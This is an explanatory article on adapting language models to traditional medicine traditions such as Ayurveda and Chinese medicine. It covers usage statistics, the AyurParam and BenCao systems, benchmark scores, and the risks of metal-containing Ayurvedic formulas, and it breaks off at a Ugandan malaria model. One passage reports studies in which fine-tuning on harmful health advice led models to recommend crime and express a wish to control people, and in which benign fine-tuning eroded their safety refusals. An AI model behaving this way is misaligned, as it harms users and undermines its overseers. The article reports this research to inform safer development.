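# Culturally adapted language models for non-Western medical traditions

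## Traditional medicine and how language models are adapted to it

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Chatbots run on such models, and many people now ask them medical questions. Most of the medical knowledge in a general-purpose model comes from biomedicine, which is based on the biological sciences and clinical trials and is practised worldwide. Developers have begun to adapt these models to traditional medicine, meaning health knowledge and practice, written or oral, that is rooted in a particular culture's theories and experience. Their systems cover Ayurveda (the classical medicine of India), Chinese and Tibetan medicine, and African herbal knowledge. These systems are hard to judge, in large part because a model might repeat a tradition's teaching correctly and still give advice that harms a patient or does nothing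 for them.

### Codified and oral traditions

The World Health Organization (WHO) overview *Traditional medicine* refers to "codified or non-codified systems" that differ from biomedicine and are older than it. Whether a tradition is codified determines what material developers can use to build a model. A codified tradition has canonical texts, formal training and often state licensing. Students of Ayurveda in India read Sanskrit treatises such as the *Charaka Samhita*, roughly two thousand years old, take a university degree and register with the state. Ayurveda's explicit theory holds that three principles called doshas (vata, pitta and kapha) govern the body, that every person has an individual constitution, and that illness follows when the doshas go out of balance. Developers can scan the books and test a model on old examination papers.

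Redvers, Menzel and colleagues (2025), Indigenous authors from seven countries, report in *Indigenous rights, health and traditional medicine systems* that among the Ogiek of Kenya only people with a gift of "healing hands" may collect, prepare and administer medicinal plants, and that women healers often take charge of childbirth, fertility problems and sick children. The knowledge depends on the land where the plants grow, so forced evictions have interrupted both the treatment and the teaching. Adapting a language model to this medicine would require somebody to record the healers first, because there is no book to scan. Many communities have strict rules about who may hold such knowledge and how it passes on, so recording it may break those rules.

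"Non-Western" is a poor name for these traditions because it groups them by what they are not, and they disagree with one another about the body. For a burning pain in the upper abdomen, an Ayurvedic physician may suspect an excess of pitta, the dosha associated with heat. A practitioner of Chinese medicine examines the tongue and pulse to identify a pattern, perhaps heat in the stomach from a disturbance of the liver's qi (vital energy), and prescribes accordingly. In southeast Nigeria a dibia, a traditional healer, may turn to divination, as Anyikwa (2024) describes in *Exploring the role of divination in traditional medicine in Africa*. Tibetan medicine is closely related to Ayurveda and also has three humours, but it has its own canonical text and drugs, so a model that answers a question about Tibetan medicine with Ayurvedic treatment has made a mistake. The name also implies that biomedicine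 is Western, though it is the everyday medicine of hospitals in Lagos and Chengdu.

### How many people use it

The largest figures on the use of traditional medicine come from governments. According to *Mapping the application of artificial intelligence in traditional medicine* (2025), a brief by WHO and ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technology, 170 of the 194 WHO Member States report use. This figure doesn't measure how many people in each country use it. In December 2025 the director of WHO's traditional medicine centre said that the vast majority of Member States report use by 40 to 90% of their populations, according to UN News' *Traditional medicine use is now a global reality* (2025). A year later the WHO Global Traditional Medicine Centre's newsletter *December 2027 News and Events* (2026), whose title has the wrong year, gave the same range for 90% of Member States.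 According to WHO's global report for 2024, 106 states, or 55% of the membership, completed its latest survey. If the range comes from that survey, the 90% must be a share of the states that answered.

A stronger claim about Africa is that 80% of the population relies on traditional medicine for primary care. The WHO Regional Office for Africa's *Traditional Medicine* page puts the figure at 70 to 80%. In *Do 80% of South Africans regularly consult traditional healers?*, the fact-checking organisation Africa Check traced the number through a chain of WHO documents to one passage in a 1983 book. In that passage, WHO adviser Robert Bannerman wrote, without giving data, that healers, herbalists and traditional midwives serve disadvantaged groups who make up about 80% of the world's population and have no easy access to permanent health care. Later authors turned this figure for people worldwide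 who lack easy access to care into a share of Africans who use healers.

Surveys give far lower numbers. *Use of traditional medicine in middle-income countries* (Oyebode, Kandala and colleagues, 2016) analysed interviews conducted between 2007 and 2010 with 35,334 adults in six countries. Interviewers asked where people had gone most often for care over three years, and which providers they had visited in the past twelve months.

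| Country | Traditional practitioner was the most frequent source of care, past 3 years | At least one visit to a traditional practitioner, past 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| India | 11.7% | 19.0% |
| China | 0.3% | 9.4% |
| Ghana | 2.1% | 1.5% |
| South Africa | 1.7% | 0.02% |
| Mexico | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Russia | 0.03% | 0.04% |

The African rows contain some inconsistencies. In South Africa, 40 respondents named a traditional practitioner as their most frequent source of care, yet only three reported a visit in the past year. For Ghana, the article's text gives the first-column figure as 1.5%, but its table gives 2.1%. Neither discrepancy is nearly large enough to close the gap to 80%, and other South African surveys found figures of the same order of magnitude. Africa Check cites one from 2014 in which 0.5% of households normally consulted a traditional healer.

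These surveys, however, counted only visits to practitioners, so they missed people who boil leaves at home. Oyebode and colleagues also concede that patients of a state-accredited Ayurvedic doctor may not have thought of the visit as "traditional". Later work suggests that the omission of home use is large. *Use of traditional medicine for hypertension, diabetes and hypercholesterolaemia* (Sulola, Sibai and colleagues, 2025) pooled 71 national surveys from low- and middle-income countries. Among people with a diagnosis, 14.7% of those with diabetes, 12.4% of those with high cholesterol and 8.1% of those with high blood pressure were currently taking medicinal plants or traditional remedies for it. The shares varied widely between countries, ranging for blood pressure from 1.0% in Kenya to 45.4% in Paraguay. Only about half of those using remedies for diabetes or blood pressure had ever seen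 a traditional healer about the condition.

Broader survey questions produce still higher figures. *Data on the use of traditional and complementary medicine* cites an Indian survey of 2022–23 in which almost half of respondents had used Ayush, the government's term for Ayurveda and related systems, to prevent or treat illness in the past year. It also cites a figure of 71.3% for the Republic of Korea in 2011. No survey supports the claim that 80% of Africans *rely* on traditional medicine, and in the countries with good data, reliance on healers is rare. More Africans certainly use some herbal remedy in a given year than rely on healers. The 80% figure still appears in research. Anyikwa repeats it and cites, as evidence of heavy reliance on healers, Oyebode and colleagues, who concluded the opposite.

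In the pooled surveys, 3.2% of people with diagnosed diabetes used traditional remedies alone, while more than 10% combined them with prescribed drugs. Someone who asks a chatbot about a herb for diabetes is therefore quite likely to be taking prescribed drugs for it too.

### How developers train and adapt a model

A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training software splits a very large body of text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each position, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the software adjusts the weights slightly to make the token that actually follows more probable. This reduces the sum of −log *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁) over the whole text, where *x*ₜ is the token at position *t*. Developers then train the model further on example conversations and on ratings of its answers, so that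 it responds to a question instead of continuing it. The first and largest stage does not check whether the text is true, so the model learns to treat frequent statements as probable and learns little about traditions that people have seldom written about.

Suppose a user asks what Ayurveda advises for joints that ache in cold weather. A developer can improve an existing model's answer in three ways.

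The cheapest way to adapt a language model to a medical tradition is prompting, which means putting instructions before the question, such as to answer as an Ayurvedic physician would, name the dosha involved, and send the user to a doctor if there is fever or swelling. Prompting doesn't change the model's weights, so the model can draw only on what it learned in training and what is in the prompt. An instruction to sound Ayurvedic may therefore produce the vocabulary without the knowledge.

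In retrieval, the developer splits a library of texts into passages and converts each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a user asks a question, the software converts it the same way, finds the passages whose numbers are closest, and adds them to the prompt as a basis for the answer. Users can see the source, and the developer can add or remove texts quickly. Retrieval fails when the search finds the wrong passage or the model misinterprets the right one. Both errors are more likely with old treatises written in verse and full of terms that have no modern equivalent.

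Fine-tuning changes the model's weights. The developer collects examples, typically thousands of questions with approved answers, and continues training the model on them so that it tends to give similar answers. The model can then answer without looking up documents. But no one can identify which weights store a given remedy, so a single text is hard to remove later. Developers disagree about whether fine-tuning is worth the effort when retrieval is available.

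Adjusting every weight of a large model takes expensive hardware, so small teams mostly use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which researchers at Microsoft introduced in 2021. A model's weights are stored in large tables, or matrices. LoRA freezes each chosen matrix *W* and adds the product of two thin matrices, so the model computes with *W* + *BA*. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights. If *B* has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and *A* has 16 rows and 4,096 columns, together they hold 131,072 weights, less than 1% of the original, and training changes only these. The number 16 is the rank, which the developer chooses. A low rank limits how complicated the change can be. It is usually enough to alter style and emphasis, but less certain to be enough when a model has to learn a body of medicine that barely appeared in its earlier training data.

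### What "validated" can mean

Developers often describe their data or their models' answers as validated, a word that covers three separate properties. Fidelity is how well an answer matches what the tradition teaches. Safety is whether an answer could lead to harm, such as poisoning, a wrong dose, a drug interaction, or a delay in treating a serious illness. Efficacy is whether a treatment improves patients' health compared with not using it or using something else. Trained practitioners can check fidelity, as can community members where the knowledge is oral. Their experience may also alert them to dangers, particularly quick and obvious ones, but slow kidney damage is much harder to notice from one practice. Establishing efficacy requires comparing groups of patients.

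A case from the Democratic Republic of the Congo shows how the three can differ. WHO and ITU summarise a project in which people at IBI-Village named 40 plants they use against influenza, including *Ocimum gratissimum*, a relative of basil. The researchers then used a computer to simulate how compounds from the plants, particularly eugenol, would bind to their molecular targets. WHO and ITU describe this as "validating traditional uses through molecular modelling".

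A chatbot fine-tuned on those interviews might recommend *Ocimum gratissimum* for influenza. That answer would be faithful to what the villagers reported, but it would fail as safety advice, because neither the interviews nor the simulations established a dose, who should avoid the plant, or what happens when a patient takes it with other medicines. There would also be too little evidence that the treatment works. A molecule that fits a protein in a simulation may never reach that protein in a sick person, and someone who boils the leaves takes in a mixture of compounds, not pure eugenol. The plant may well help, and the project gave a reason to test it, but no patient with influenza took part in the work that WHO and ITU describe.

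WHO does not accept long use as a substitute for such tests. It declared in 2023 that "centuries of use are not a guarantee of efficacy", as reported by Medical Xpress (2023), and its regional director for the Western Pacific repeated the point in October 2026, according to Xinhua's *China plays important role in advancing traditional medicine globally, WHO official says* (2026). Anyikwa argues that divination strengthens a patient's trust in the healer, and that this trust is part of how the treatment works. If he is right, a trial that compares the herb with a placebo leaves out something the tradition regards as essential. Researchers could instead compare the whole consultation, including the ritual, with ordinary care. Anyikwa's essay is a reflection and has no patient data of its own, so the size of any such effect remains an open question.

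### Health epistemology

These disagreements reflect different health epistemologies. A health epistemology is a tradition's account of what counts as a medical fact, what counts as evidence for it, and what gives someone the authority to state it. Biomedicine ranks a controlled trial above a physician's experience. The *Charaka Samhita* recognises four routes to knowledge: the testimony of reliable authorities, perception, inference, and reasoning that weighs several causes together. For the healers Anyikwa describes, authority could come from people's belief that the gods had chosen them.

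A developer adopts one of these accounts, knowingly or not, when choosing training texts, reviewers and a test's answer key. Sanskrit treatises and pharmacology abstracts about Indian plants can both be called Ayurvedic data, but a model trained on the treatises will explain turmeric by its taste and heating quality, while one trained on the abstracts will explain it by curcumin. A herbalist from IBI-Village might approve the answer about *Ocimum gratissimum* that a pharmacologist would reject, and each would be correctly applying the standards of their training. The answer key lists the responses that a test counts as right. A score of 80% means that the model's answers matched the key on 80% of the questions, and whoever wrote the key has already decided which tradition's claims count as facts.

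Redvers and colleagues object to a similar habit in health policy. They argue that governments and funders tend to fit Indigenous medicine into biomedical systems and judge it by outside methods, which alters the medicine. They prefer partnership to "integration". Their objection is hard to answer on questions of fidelity, because only the tradition can determine what it teaches. It is weaker on efficacy, because a fall in a patient's blood sugar can be measured whatever theory the healer holds, though people may still disagree about whether blood sugar is the outcome that matters most.

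The Ogiek rule about healing hands governs who may give a remedy as well as what the remedy is. An answer key can't test for this, because a chatbot could name the right plant and preparation and still not be entitled, by Ogiek standards, to give the remedy.

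## AyurParam and the case for and against fine-tuning

AyurParam is a small language model fine-tuned to answer questions about Ayurveda in English and Hindi. BharatGen, a government-backed Indian consortium that includes IIT Bombay, published it in late 2025. The developers described how they made the training data and tested the model on thousands of Ayurvedic exam questions, so AyurParam is a good case for asking whether fine-tuning is worth the effort.

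### How BharatGen built the model

AyurParam started from Param-1-2.9B, a general model with 2.9 billion weights. *PARAM-1 BharatGen 2.9B Model* (Pundalik, Sawarkar and colleagues, 2025) describes training that model from scratch on only Hindi and English. BharatGen reports that this stage used 7.5 trillion tokens and that the model was then trained on 0.8 million examples to follow instructions.

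Gorugantu, Nauman and colleagues (2025) chose the Ayurvedic material for *AyurParam* by first listing subjects from India's undergraduate and postgraduate Ayurveda courses and from the classical compendia, so that easily available texts, such as manuals of panchakarma (cleansing treatments), would not dominate. They then collected about 1,000 books and documents in Sanskrit, Hindi, Marathi and English, totalling some 150,000 pages and 54.5 million words. Roughly 600 came from public archives and 400 from institutional or government repositories. Of these, they used only the texts with a clear open licence for training, but they do not report how many qualified.

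The developers used Qwen3-235B, a much larger general model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to turn each passage into questions and answers for training. They instructed it to add nothing from outside the passage and to give no prescriptive advice. Ayurvedic practitioners then reviewed the results for 50 to 300 pages from each of ten books, at most 2% of the collection. They found over-generalisation, hidden assumptions and reasoning that the passages did not support, so the developers tightened the instructions.

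Software did most of the remaining checking. It rejected answers with banned phrases and measured how many words each answer shared with its passage. A language model assessed the doubtful cases, and practitioners audited only samples of those cases, of badly scanned pages and of high-stakes subjects such as surgery. These checks are much more likely to catch an answer that strays from its passage than one that repeats a scanning error or a poor translation. Gorugantu and colleagues say they monitored agreement between reviewers, but they report neither the level of agreement nor an error rate for the finished AyurParam data.

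The finished set had about 4.75 million examples: 1.27 million plain questions and answers, 0.9 million multiple-choice and similar items, 1.51 million multi-turn conversations that work through a problem, and 1.07 million questions about a supplied passage. That is more than thirty examples for every page collected. Gorugantu and colleagues do not say whether the Hindi examples were drawn directly from the sources or translated from the English ones. Training went through the whole set three times in batches of 1,024, or about 14,000 updates to the weights, and took roughly two days on one server. The researchers mention no LoRA adapter, so they presumably adjusted all of the weights.

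### The scores on BhashaBench-Ayur

BharatGen also built BhashaBench-Ayur, which contains 14,963 questions, 9,348 in English and 5,615 in Hindi. More than 98% are multiple choice. In *BHASHABENCH V1*, Devane, Nauman and colleagues (2025) took the questions from published papers of Indian government and institutional exams, including the national entrance test for postgraduate Ayurveda courses. They used a language model to extract the questions from scanned papers, and told it never to skip a question and to make up placeholder options where the originals were illegible. The accuracy of the questions therefore depended heavily on the experts who later checked them against the original papers.

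Random guessing on four-option questions scores 25% on average. If a model answers a share *k* of the questions correctly without guessing and guesses at random on the rest, its expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. Solving for *k* gives the last column below. This estimate is crude because models' guesses are often better than random, but it shows the gaps better than the raw scores do.

| Model | All questions | English | Hindi | Estimated share known |
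|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 32.68% | 35.22% | 28.46% | 10% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 33.20% | 35.31% | 29.67% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 37.34% | 40.61% | 31.90% | 16% |
| Gemma-2-27B, instruction-tuned | 37.99% | 40.45% | 33.89% | 17% |
| **AyurParam-2.9B** | **39.97%** | **41.12%** | **38.04%** | **20%** |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 45.99% | 51.38% | 37.03% | 28% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 47.53% | 50.70% | 42.26% | 30% |
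| gpt-oss-120b | 52.78% | 55.62% | 48.05% | 37% |
| Qwen3-235B | 58.20% | 60.25% | 54.78% | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 59.74% | 62.75% | 54.73% | 46% |

Gorugantu and colleagues present AyurParam as the best model of its size and competitive with much larger ones. Their table goes up to the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-27B, which AyurParam beats by two points. Without instruction tuning, the same Gemma model scores 47.53%. Devane and colleagues scored open models by taking the option with the highest probability, which may favor models that only continue text over those trained for conversation. This method probably explains part of the instruction-tuned Gemma's lower score. The AyurParam paper also omits the strongest models in the benchmark table. BharatGen's *BhashaBench-Ayur (BBA)* page more modestly describes AyurParam as "competitive but not superior" to large general models.

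BharatGen does not appear to have published a comparison of AyurParam with its base model, and without one, outsiders cannot tell how much fine-tuning raised the Ayurveda scores. Devane and colleagues list a model called "Param-1", but its three Ayurveda scores are identical to AyurParam's to the second decimal. Its finance scores are identical to those of another fine-tuned model, described on BharatGen's *FinanceParam* page. The "Param-1" row thus seems to show a different fine-tuned model for each subject under the base model's name.

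AyurParam's lead of about seven points over Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on Ayurveda questions probably comes partly from its Ayurvedic training data, though the evidence is indirect. FinanceParam has the same base model, Param-1, and a similar recipe, but it scores 31.42% on finance questions, below Qwen's 33.09%. If AyurParam led only because Param-1 is a strong small model, FinanceParam should have led too.

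It is harder to tell what the model gained from that data. It may have learned Ayurveda, or it may have got better at multiple-choice questions by practising on 0.9 million objective-style items. The training data may also have included some of the test questions, because educational books often reprint old examination papers. Gorugantu and colleagues report no search for such overlaps. They could separate these explanations by training a second copy of Param-1 on multiple-choice questions about another subject, and by removing every test question that closely matches a training example.

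The AyurParam paper offers little evidence for its claims about reasoning. BhashaBench-Ayur has only 27 questions that ask whether a stated reason explains an assertion, and AyurParam got 12 right. It also got 10 of 41 column-matching questions right, about what guessing would give. The paper's conclusion praises the model's performance in multi-turn conversations, which the benchmark does not test.

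Even a large and clean gain would show only that the model follows the modern Indian syllabus more closely, not what happens when a patient describes symptoms in their own words and receives a paragraph of advice. Gorugantu and colleagues acknowledge that no practitioners evaluated the model's written answers and that the model lacks explicit safety mechanisms.

### The case for fine-tuning

The argument for building a model like AyurParam has four premises: general models are trained on too little material about Ayurveda to answer questions about it well; further training fills that gap; a small specialised model can run cheaply on local machines; and people will ask chatbots about Ayurveda whatever developers do, so they should have one trained on the subject.

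Small general models clearly have too little knowledge of Ayurveda, since they score only a little above chance. The same is partly true of large models. GPT-4o correctly answers 76% of BhashaBench's questions on Indian law but only 60% of those on Ayurveda. In BharatGen's breakdown by subject, the best score in research and statistics, which is hardly specific to Ayurveda, is 91%. The best score in pharmacology and therapeutics, the subject that matters most to someone looking for a remedy, is 49%. But AyurParam scores lower than the large models, so their lack of knowledge isn't a reason to prefer it. The models in the table also date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably do better.

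The premise that training supplies the missing knowledge is the weakest of the four. After training on 4.75 million examples, AyurParam appears to have learned the answers to about a fifth of the exam questions. Qwen3-235B, which generated those examples, has learned more than twice as many without any Ayurvedic fine-tuning. A developer who can afford to run Qwen3-235B would get better exam answers from it than from the small model trained on its output, and giving it the relevant passage might well improve them further.

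*Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (Ovadia et al., 2023) compared retrieval with further training as ways to give small models new information, and retrieval consistently did better. Training results improved when the models saw the same fact in many wordings, which is a point in favour of AyurParam's thirty examples per page. The tests covered general academic subjects and recent news, not Sanskrit medicine, where finding the right passage is harder.

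The premise holds up best in Hindi. AyurParam scores only 3 points lower in Hindi than in English, compared with drops of 8 for GPT-4o and 14 for DeepSeek-V3, though Gorugantu and colleagues list the lower Hindi score as a limitation. In Hindi, AyurParam scores slightly above DeepSeek-V3, which is more than two hundred times its size. Some of that advantage may come from Param-1's bilingual training rather than the fine-tuning. Two languages are also few for India. *BhashaBench-Multi*, a newer test on AIKosh, the government's AI portal, covers the same subjects in 22 Indian languages and English.

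The premise about cost is sound. A model with 2.9 billion weights takes up less than six gigabytes at the usual precision, and *AyurParam GGUF*, by A-Aryam, offers a compressed copy that runs on a personal computer. A clinic with a poor connection could use it offline, and patients' questions would not leave the clinic. But a small model doesn't have to be fine-tuned, since it can use retrieval instead. Retrieval is harder with Param-1 because of its maximum length, which FinanceParam inherits and lists on its page as 2,048 tokens. The instructions, retrieved passages, question and answer must all fit into about 1,500 English words, or fewer Hindi words if those take more tokens. This gives a developer committed to Param-1 a reason to prefer fine-tuning, though a developer who is free to choose could use another small model that accepts much longer inputs.

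Users will certainly ask about Ayurveda, including people who combine traditional remedies with prescribed drugs, and this is a good reason for chatbots to be able to discuss it. The best system for these people is whichever gives them the safest useful answer. A fine-tuned model without safeguards may be worse for them than a general chatbot that has less knowledge of Ayurveda but refers them to their doctor. AyurParam's purpose is also drifting. Gorugantu and colleagues presented the data as meant for research and education rather than prescribing, but BharatGen lists the model under healthcare on the government portal and says it can handle "clinical guidance". A-Aryam's page includes a sample question about the Ayurvedic treatment of a disease.

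### What fine-tuning can damage

When training adjusts weights to fit new examples, it also changes weights that earlier abilities depend on. Researchers call the resulting loss catastrophic forgetting. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), Biderman and colleagues trained models further on programming and mathematics, then tested their general abilities. Adjusting all the weights taught the models more about the new subject than LoRA did but also made them forget more. An Ayurvedic chatbot would need to keep elementary biomedical knowledge, such as that pain spreading from the chest to the arm needs an ambulance, or that a patient shouldn't stop taking insulin. Gorugantu and colleagues report no tests outside Ayurveda, so the size of any loss is unknown.

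Fine-tuning a model on new facts can also make it fabricate more. Gekhman and colleagues tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They sorted factual questions by whether a model could already answer them, then fine-tuned copies of it on different mixtures of known and unknown facts. The models learned the unknown facts slowly, and as they did, they gave more wrong answers to questions they could previously answer correctly. A likely explanation is that training on unknown facts teaches a model to state things it has no basis for, and it then does so on other questions too. Stopping the training early avoided most of the damage. The experiment used short questions about people, places and works, so it can't be used to estimate how often AyurParam invents a verse or an ingredient. But a small model starts with little knowledge of Ayurveda, so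 much of its training data would be new to it.

A fine-tuned model writes fluently without citing anything, so readers can't easily tell when it has made something up. AyurParam's developers required each training answer to point to the words in the passage that supported it, and they stored details of the source with every page, but none of this reaches the user. Two treatises may give different doses of the same preparation, and an answer could mix them without any sign.

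Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety behaviour even when the examples are harmless. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi and colleagues trained a chat version of Llama 2 on ordinary instructions and answers. Afterwards, it complied with about 16% of dangerous requests, up from under 1%. Safety training is itself a late adjustment to the weights, and later training can partly undo it. Param-1's developers would need to test the model on dangerous medical requests before and after the Ayurvedic training to see whether the same thing happened.

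Two experiments from 2025 went further and deliberately used bad medical advice. For *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner and colleagues fine-tuned open models on plausible but harmful answers to health questions. They then asked about unrelated matters, such as how to make money quickly or what the models would do with power over the world. Up to 40% of the answers were what the researchers call misaligned, such as recommending crime or expressing a wish to control people. The effect appeared in models with as few as half a billion weights, far fewer than AyurParam has. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, from OpenAI, reports the same effect in GPT-4o after training on incorrect advice about health, law, car repair and other subjects. The researchers traced much of the effect to a pattern of internal activity that also appears when the model processes text by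 morally dubious characters. Further training on a few hundred good examples largely reversed the misalignment.

Neither experiment tested traditional medicine. Both used training answers that were deliberately wrong, whereas AyurParam's mostly repeat what respected books teach. The effect is still worth looking for, because a model that has learned from biomedicine that mercury is poisonous might treat answers recommending it as harmful advice. It might also treat them as a description of what a tradition holds, and earlier work favours this second possibility. *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that training on insecure computer code made models misbehave broadly, but that the effect disappeared when the user in each example had asked for insecure code for a class. An answer that begins "the *Charaka Samhita* recommends" may therefore be safer to train on than one that gives the same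 recommendation as the chatbot's own. BharatGen could check this in an afternoon by putting Turner's unrelated questions to AyurParam.

### Before and after: maternal care and rabies

Two African studies tested models with and without fine-tuning. Both concern biomedicine, so they show how fine-tuning affects health advice in general but don't measure a model's knowledge of a medical tradition.

Ajibade, Odunsi and colleagues (2026) evaluated two models that HelpMum, a Nigerian health organisation, had fine-tuned from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with LoRA. One gives advice on pregnancy and newborns, the other on vaccination. Two Nigerian doctors reviewed replies to 100 questions on each subject without knowing which model had written them. They rated each reply from 1 to 5 and marked serious problems.

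| | Pregnancy: untuned | Pregnancy: fine-tuned | Vaccination: untuned | Vaccination: fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rating | 4.07 | 4.27 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| Medical errors | 4 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Safety concerns | 8 | 3 | 3 | 15 |
| Unsuitable for the setting | 2 | 1 | 6 | 16 |

The same method improved one model and made the other worse. About two thirds of the vaccination model's safety problems involved the cold chain, the unbroken refrigeration that keeps vaccines effective. One doctor noted that the model overestimated how long a prepared vaccine lasts during a power cut.

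Ajibade and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the data. For pregnancy they had more than 36,000 examples, about 32% of which came from guides compiled by a doctor. For vaccination they had about 9,000, and about 89% of those were web pages that GPT-4o had rewritten as questions and answers, with no input from clinicians. The explanation is plausible, but the two sets differ in both size and quality, and the study can't separate the two effects. Both raters also co-wrote the study and work for HelpMum, though the paper calls them independent. That would bias them in favour of the fine-tuned models if they could guess which models those were, so the bad result for vaccination is more believable than the result for pregnancy.

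AyurParam's data resembles the vaccination set more than the pregnancy set, because a language model wrote it from documents and experts saw only samples. BharatGen's filters were stricter than any Ajibade and colleagues describe, and its dataset was about 500 times larger. But good source texts don't guarantee a safe model. The vaccination model's data also came from reputable sources, including WHO and UNICEF, and the model still gave more dangerous advice than the one it was fine-tuned from.

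The other study, *Exploring Zoonotic Disease Knowledge Through AI for Enhanced Risk, Prevention, and Response* by De Wet, Govender and colleagues, aimed to provide reliable information about rabies in Sepedi, a language spoken by more than 4.6 million South Africans. The researchers had GPT-4o write 60 questions and answers in English and translate them, and a native speaker corrected the result. They used these to fine-tune GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5 Flash, then compared each with its untuned version on new questions. The untuned GPT-4o did slightly better than the fine-tuned one on all five criteria, which included accuracy, fluency and cultural fit. The fine-tuned Gemini, however, was clearly better than the untuned one.

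The untuned models, however, had a hand-written summary of the main facts about rabies in their prompts, and De Wet and colleagues list no such summary for the fine-tuned ones. The study therefore compared a page of good information with 60 training examples. For GPT-4o, the page worked at least as well, and it is far easier to write and correct. A single Sepedi-speaking reviewer did all the scoring, so the narrow gap between the two versions of GPT-4o could easily be due to chance. The result for Gemini suggests that fine-tuning helps more when the starting model is weak in the language, which fits AyurParam's relatively good showing in Hindi.

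### BenCao: adaptation without retraining

*BenCao* (Xie, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a Chinese medicine assistant that relies on instructions and retrieval alone. Its developers call it "instruction-tuned", a term that usually implies a change to the weights, but they left ChatGPT's weights unchanged. They uploaded more than 1,000 classical and modern texts and instructed the model which file to consult, such as the *Huangdi Neijing*, the oldest canonical text of Chinese medicine, for questions about basic theory. They also instructed it to act as an experienced physician and reason in a fixed order, from symptoms to a pattern of disharmony, then to a principle of treatment, and finally to advice on food, rest and habits.

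BenCao's instructions forbid it from giving diagnoses or herbal prescriptions. When discussing health, it must say that its advice cannot replace professional advice, and it must tell people to see a professional if their symptoms persist or worsen. Three licensed physicians, each with more than ten years of experience, reviewed its answers and criticised them in plain language, and the team revised the instructions in response. The physicians thus worked much more closely with the final answers than AyurParam's reviewers, who mainly checked training data.

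BenCao is supposed to keep asking questions until it has covered 80% of the core diagnostic elements, or until two rounds add less than 10% new information. Xie and colleagues do not explain how ChatGPT would calculate either figure, and a model that follows written instructions may only approximate them.

In Xie and colleagues' tests, BenCao recognised 82.18% of herbs, against 77.78% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best general model. It scored 63.42% on sorting people into the body types of Chinese medicine, while GPT-4o without the library or instructions scored 52.90%. That ten-point difference is roughly what one would hope to see from adaptation, but it may overstate the benefit because the team checked BenCao's answers on samples from the evaluation set before release. BenCao can also query a database that the team had earlier published as a benchmark, and they do not say whether they removed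 the test questions from it. They report no test of whether users can get BenCao to write a prescription. By October 2025 it had held nearly 1,000 conversations, but the team gives no data on what happened to its users.

BenCao's and AyurParam's scores can't be compared because they come from different tests on different traditions. BenCao's team can delete a dangerous passage from its library the same day, whereas AyurParam's developers would have to retrain their model. But BenCao needs an internet connection, sends users' health questions to an American company's servers, and depends on an underlying model that the company can change at any time. For most developers, a strong general model with retrieval and firm instructions is the better first choice. Fine-tuning a small model makes sense where the system must work offline or in a language that large models handle badly, but only if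 developers test the model before and after training.

### Metals in Ayurvedic medicines

Some classical Ayurvedic medicines contain mercury, lead or arsenic on purpose. Rasa shastra, the branch of Ayurveda that prepares them, teaches that repeated heating and grinding with herbs purifies the metals and turns them into potent medicines. It is a standard university subject, and Gorugantu and colleagues included it in the list they used to guide their collection of texts.

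In *Heavy Metal Content of Ayurvedic Herbal Medicine Products* (2004), Saper and colleagues tested 70 products from Boston-area shops and found lead, mercury or arsenic in 14 of them. Four years later they tested 193 products sold online by American and Indian manufacturers. About 21% contained at least one of the metals, with rates of 41% for rasa shastra medicines and 17% for the others. Every product with metals exceeded at least one official limit for daily intake when taken as directed. Mikulski and colleagues (2017) found lead in 65% of 252 samples, but those samples came from an investigation of a cluster of lead poisoning in Iowa, so the rate does not describe the market as a whole.

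Defenders of rasa shastra object that these studies measured total metal content, not how much the body absorbs. The objection is partly valid for mercury, which the traditional process largely converts into mercury sulphide, a compound that dissolves poorly. It does not account for cases of poisoning. In 2011 and 2012, New York City's health department investigated six pregnant women with raised blood lead levels, all of whom had taken Ayurvedic medicines from India.

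The sample question on A-Aryam's page, "What is the Ayurvedic treatment for Amavata?", is a good test. Amavata is a disease of painful, swollen joints, often equated by modern practitioners with rheumatoid arthritis. One traditional formula for it, Amavatari Rasa, combines mercury and sulphur with several herbs. A model faithful to the texts should know this formula, and it would be a correct answer in an examination. The experts who checked BhashaBench-Ayur had to verify medicinal terms, herb names and therapeutic practices against the original papers, so a model could lose a mark for leaving out the mercury but would not lose one for recommending it to a patient without a warning.

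Gorugantu and colleagues filtered prescriptive treatment advice out of the training data, which may make AyurParam less likely to tell someone to take the medicine. But a patient needs only the name of a formula to order it online. The model also can't identify contaminated products. Many of the products in which Saper and colleagues found metals were not rasa shastra medicines, and classical texts can't show whether a particular factory's herbal tablets contain lead.

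Retrieval could put the classical recipe and the laboratory findings in the same answer if the developer has added both to the library. BenCao's rule against herbal formulas would avoid the danger but make the reply uninformative. A better answer would state that some traditional formulas for amavata contain mercury, advise the patient not to take them, and suggest a blood test to anyone who has already taken them.

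## Herbal advice for malaria in Uganda and for depression

Developers can at least check a model's answers about Ayurveda against textbooks and examination papers. Much of the written knowledge about herbal medicine in Uganda comes from surveys in which researchers asked healers and villagers which plants they use. A chatbot that repeats a survey entry to someone with a fever is giving medical advice, but the surveys rarely contain the evidence about doses, dangers and benefits that such advice requires. Developers have built one herbal system for malaria and another for depression.

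### The Ugandan malaria model

A 2026 preprint, *Transforming Indigenous Malaria Knowledge into Digital Health Intelligence Using Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, describes a small model that answers questions about malaria using knowledge from 11 Ugandan communities. The researchers gathered this knowledge from ethnobotanical studies (surveys of how people use plants), community health literature and documented cultural narratives. Their corpus has 38 profiles of medicinal plants, 17 ways of preventing malaria without plants, and 14 "explanatory belief pathways", presumably accounts of what people think causes the disease.

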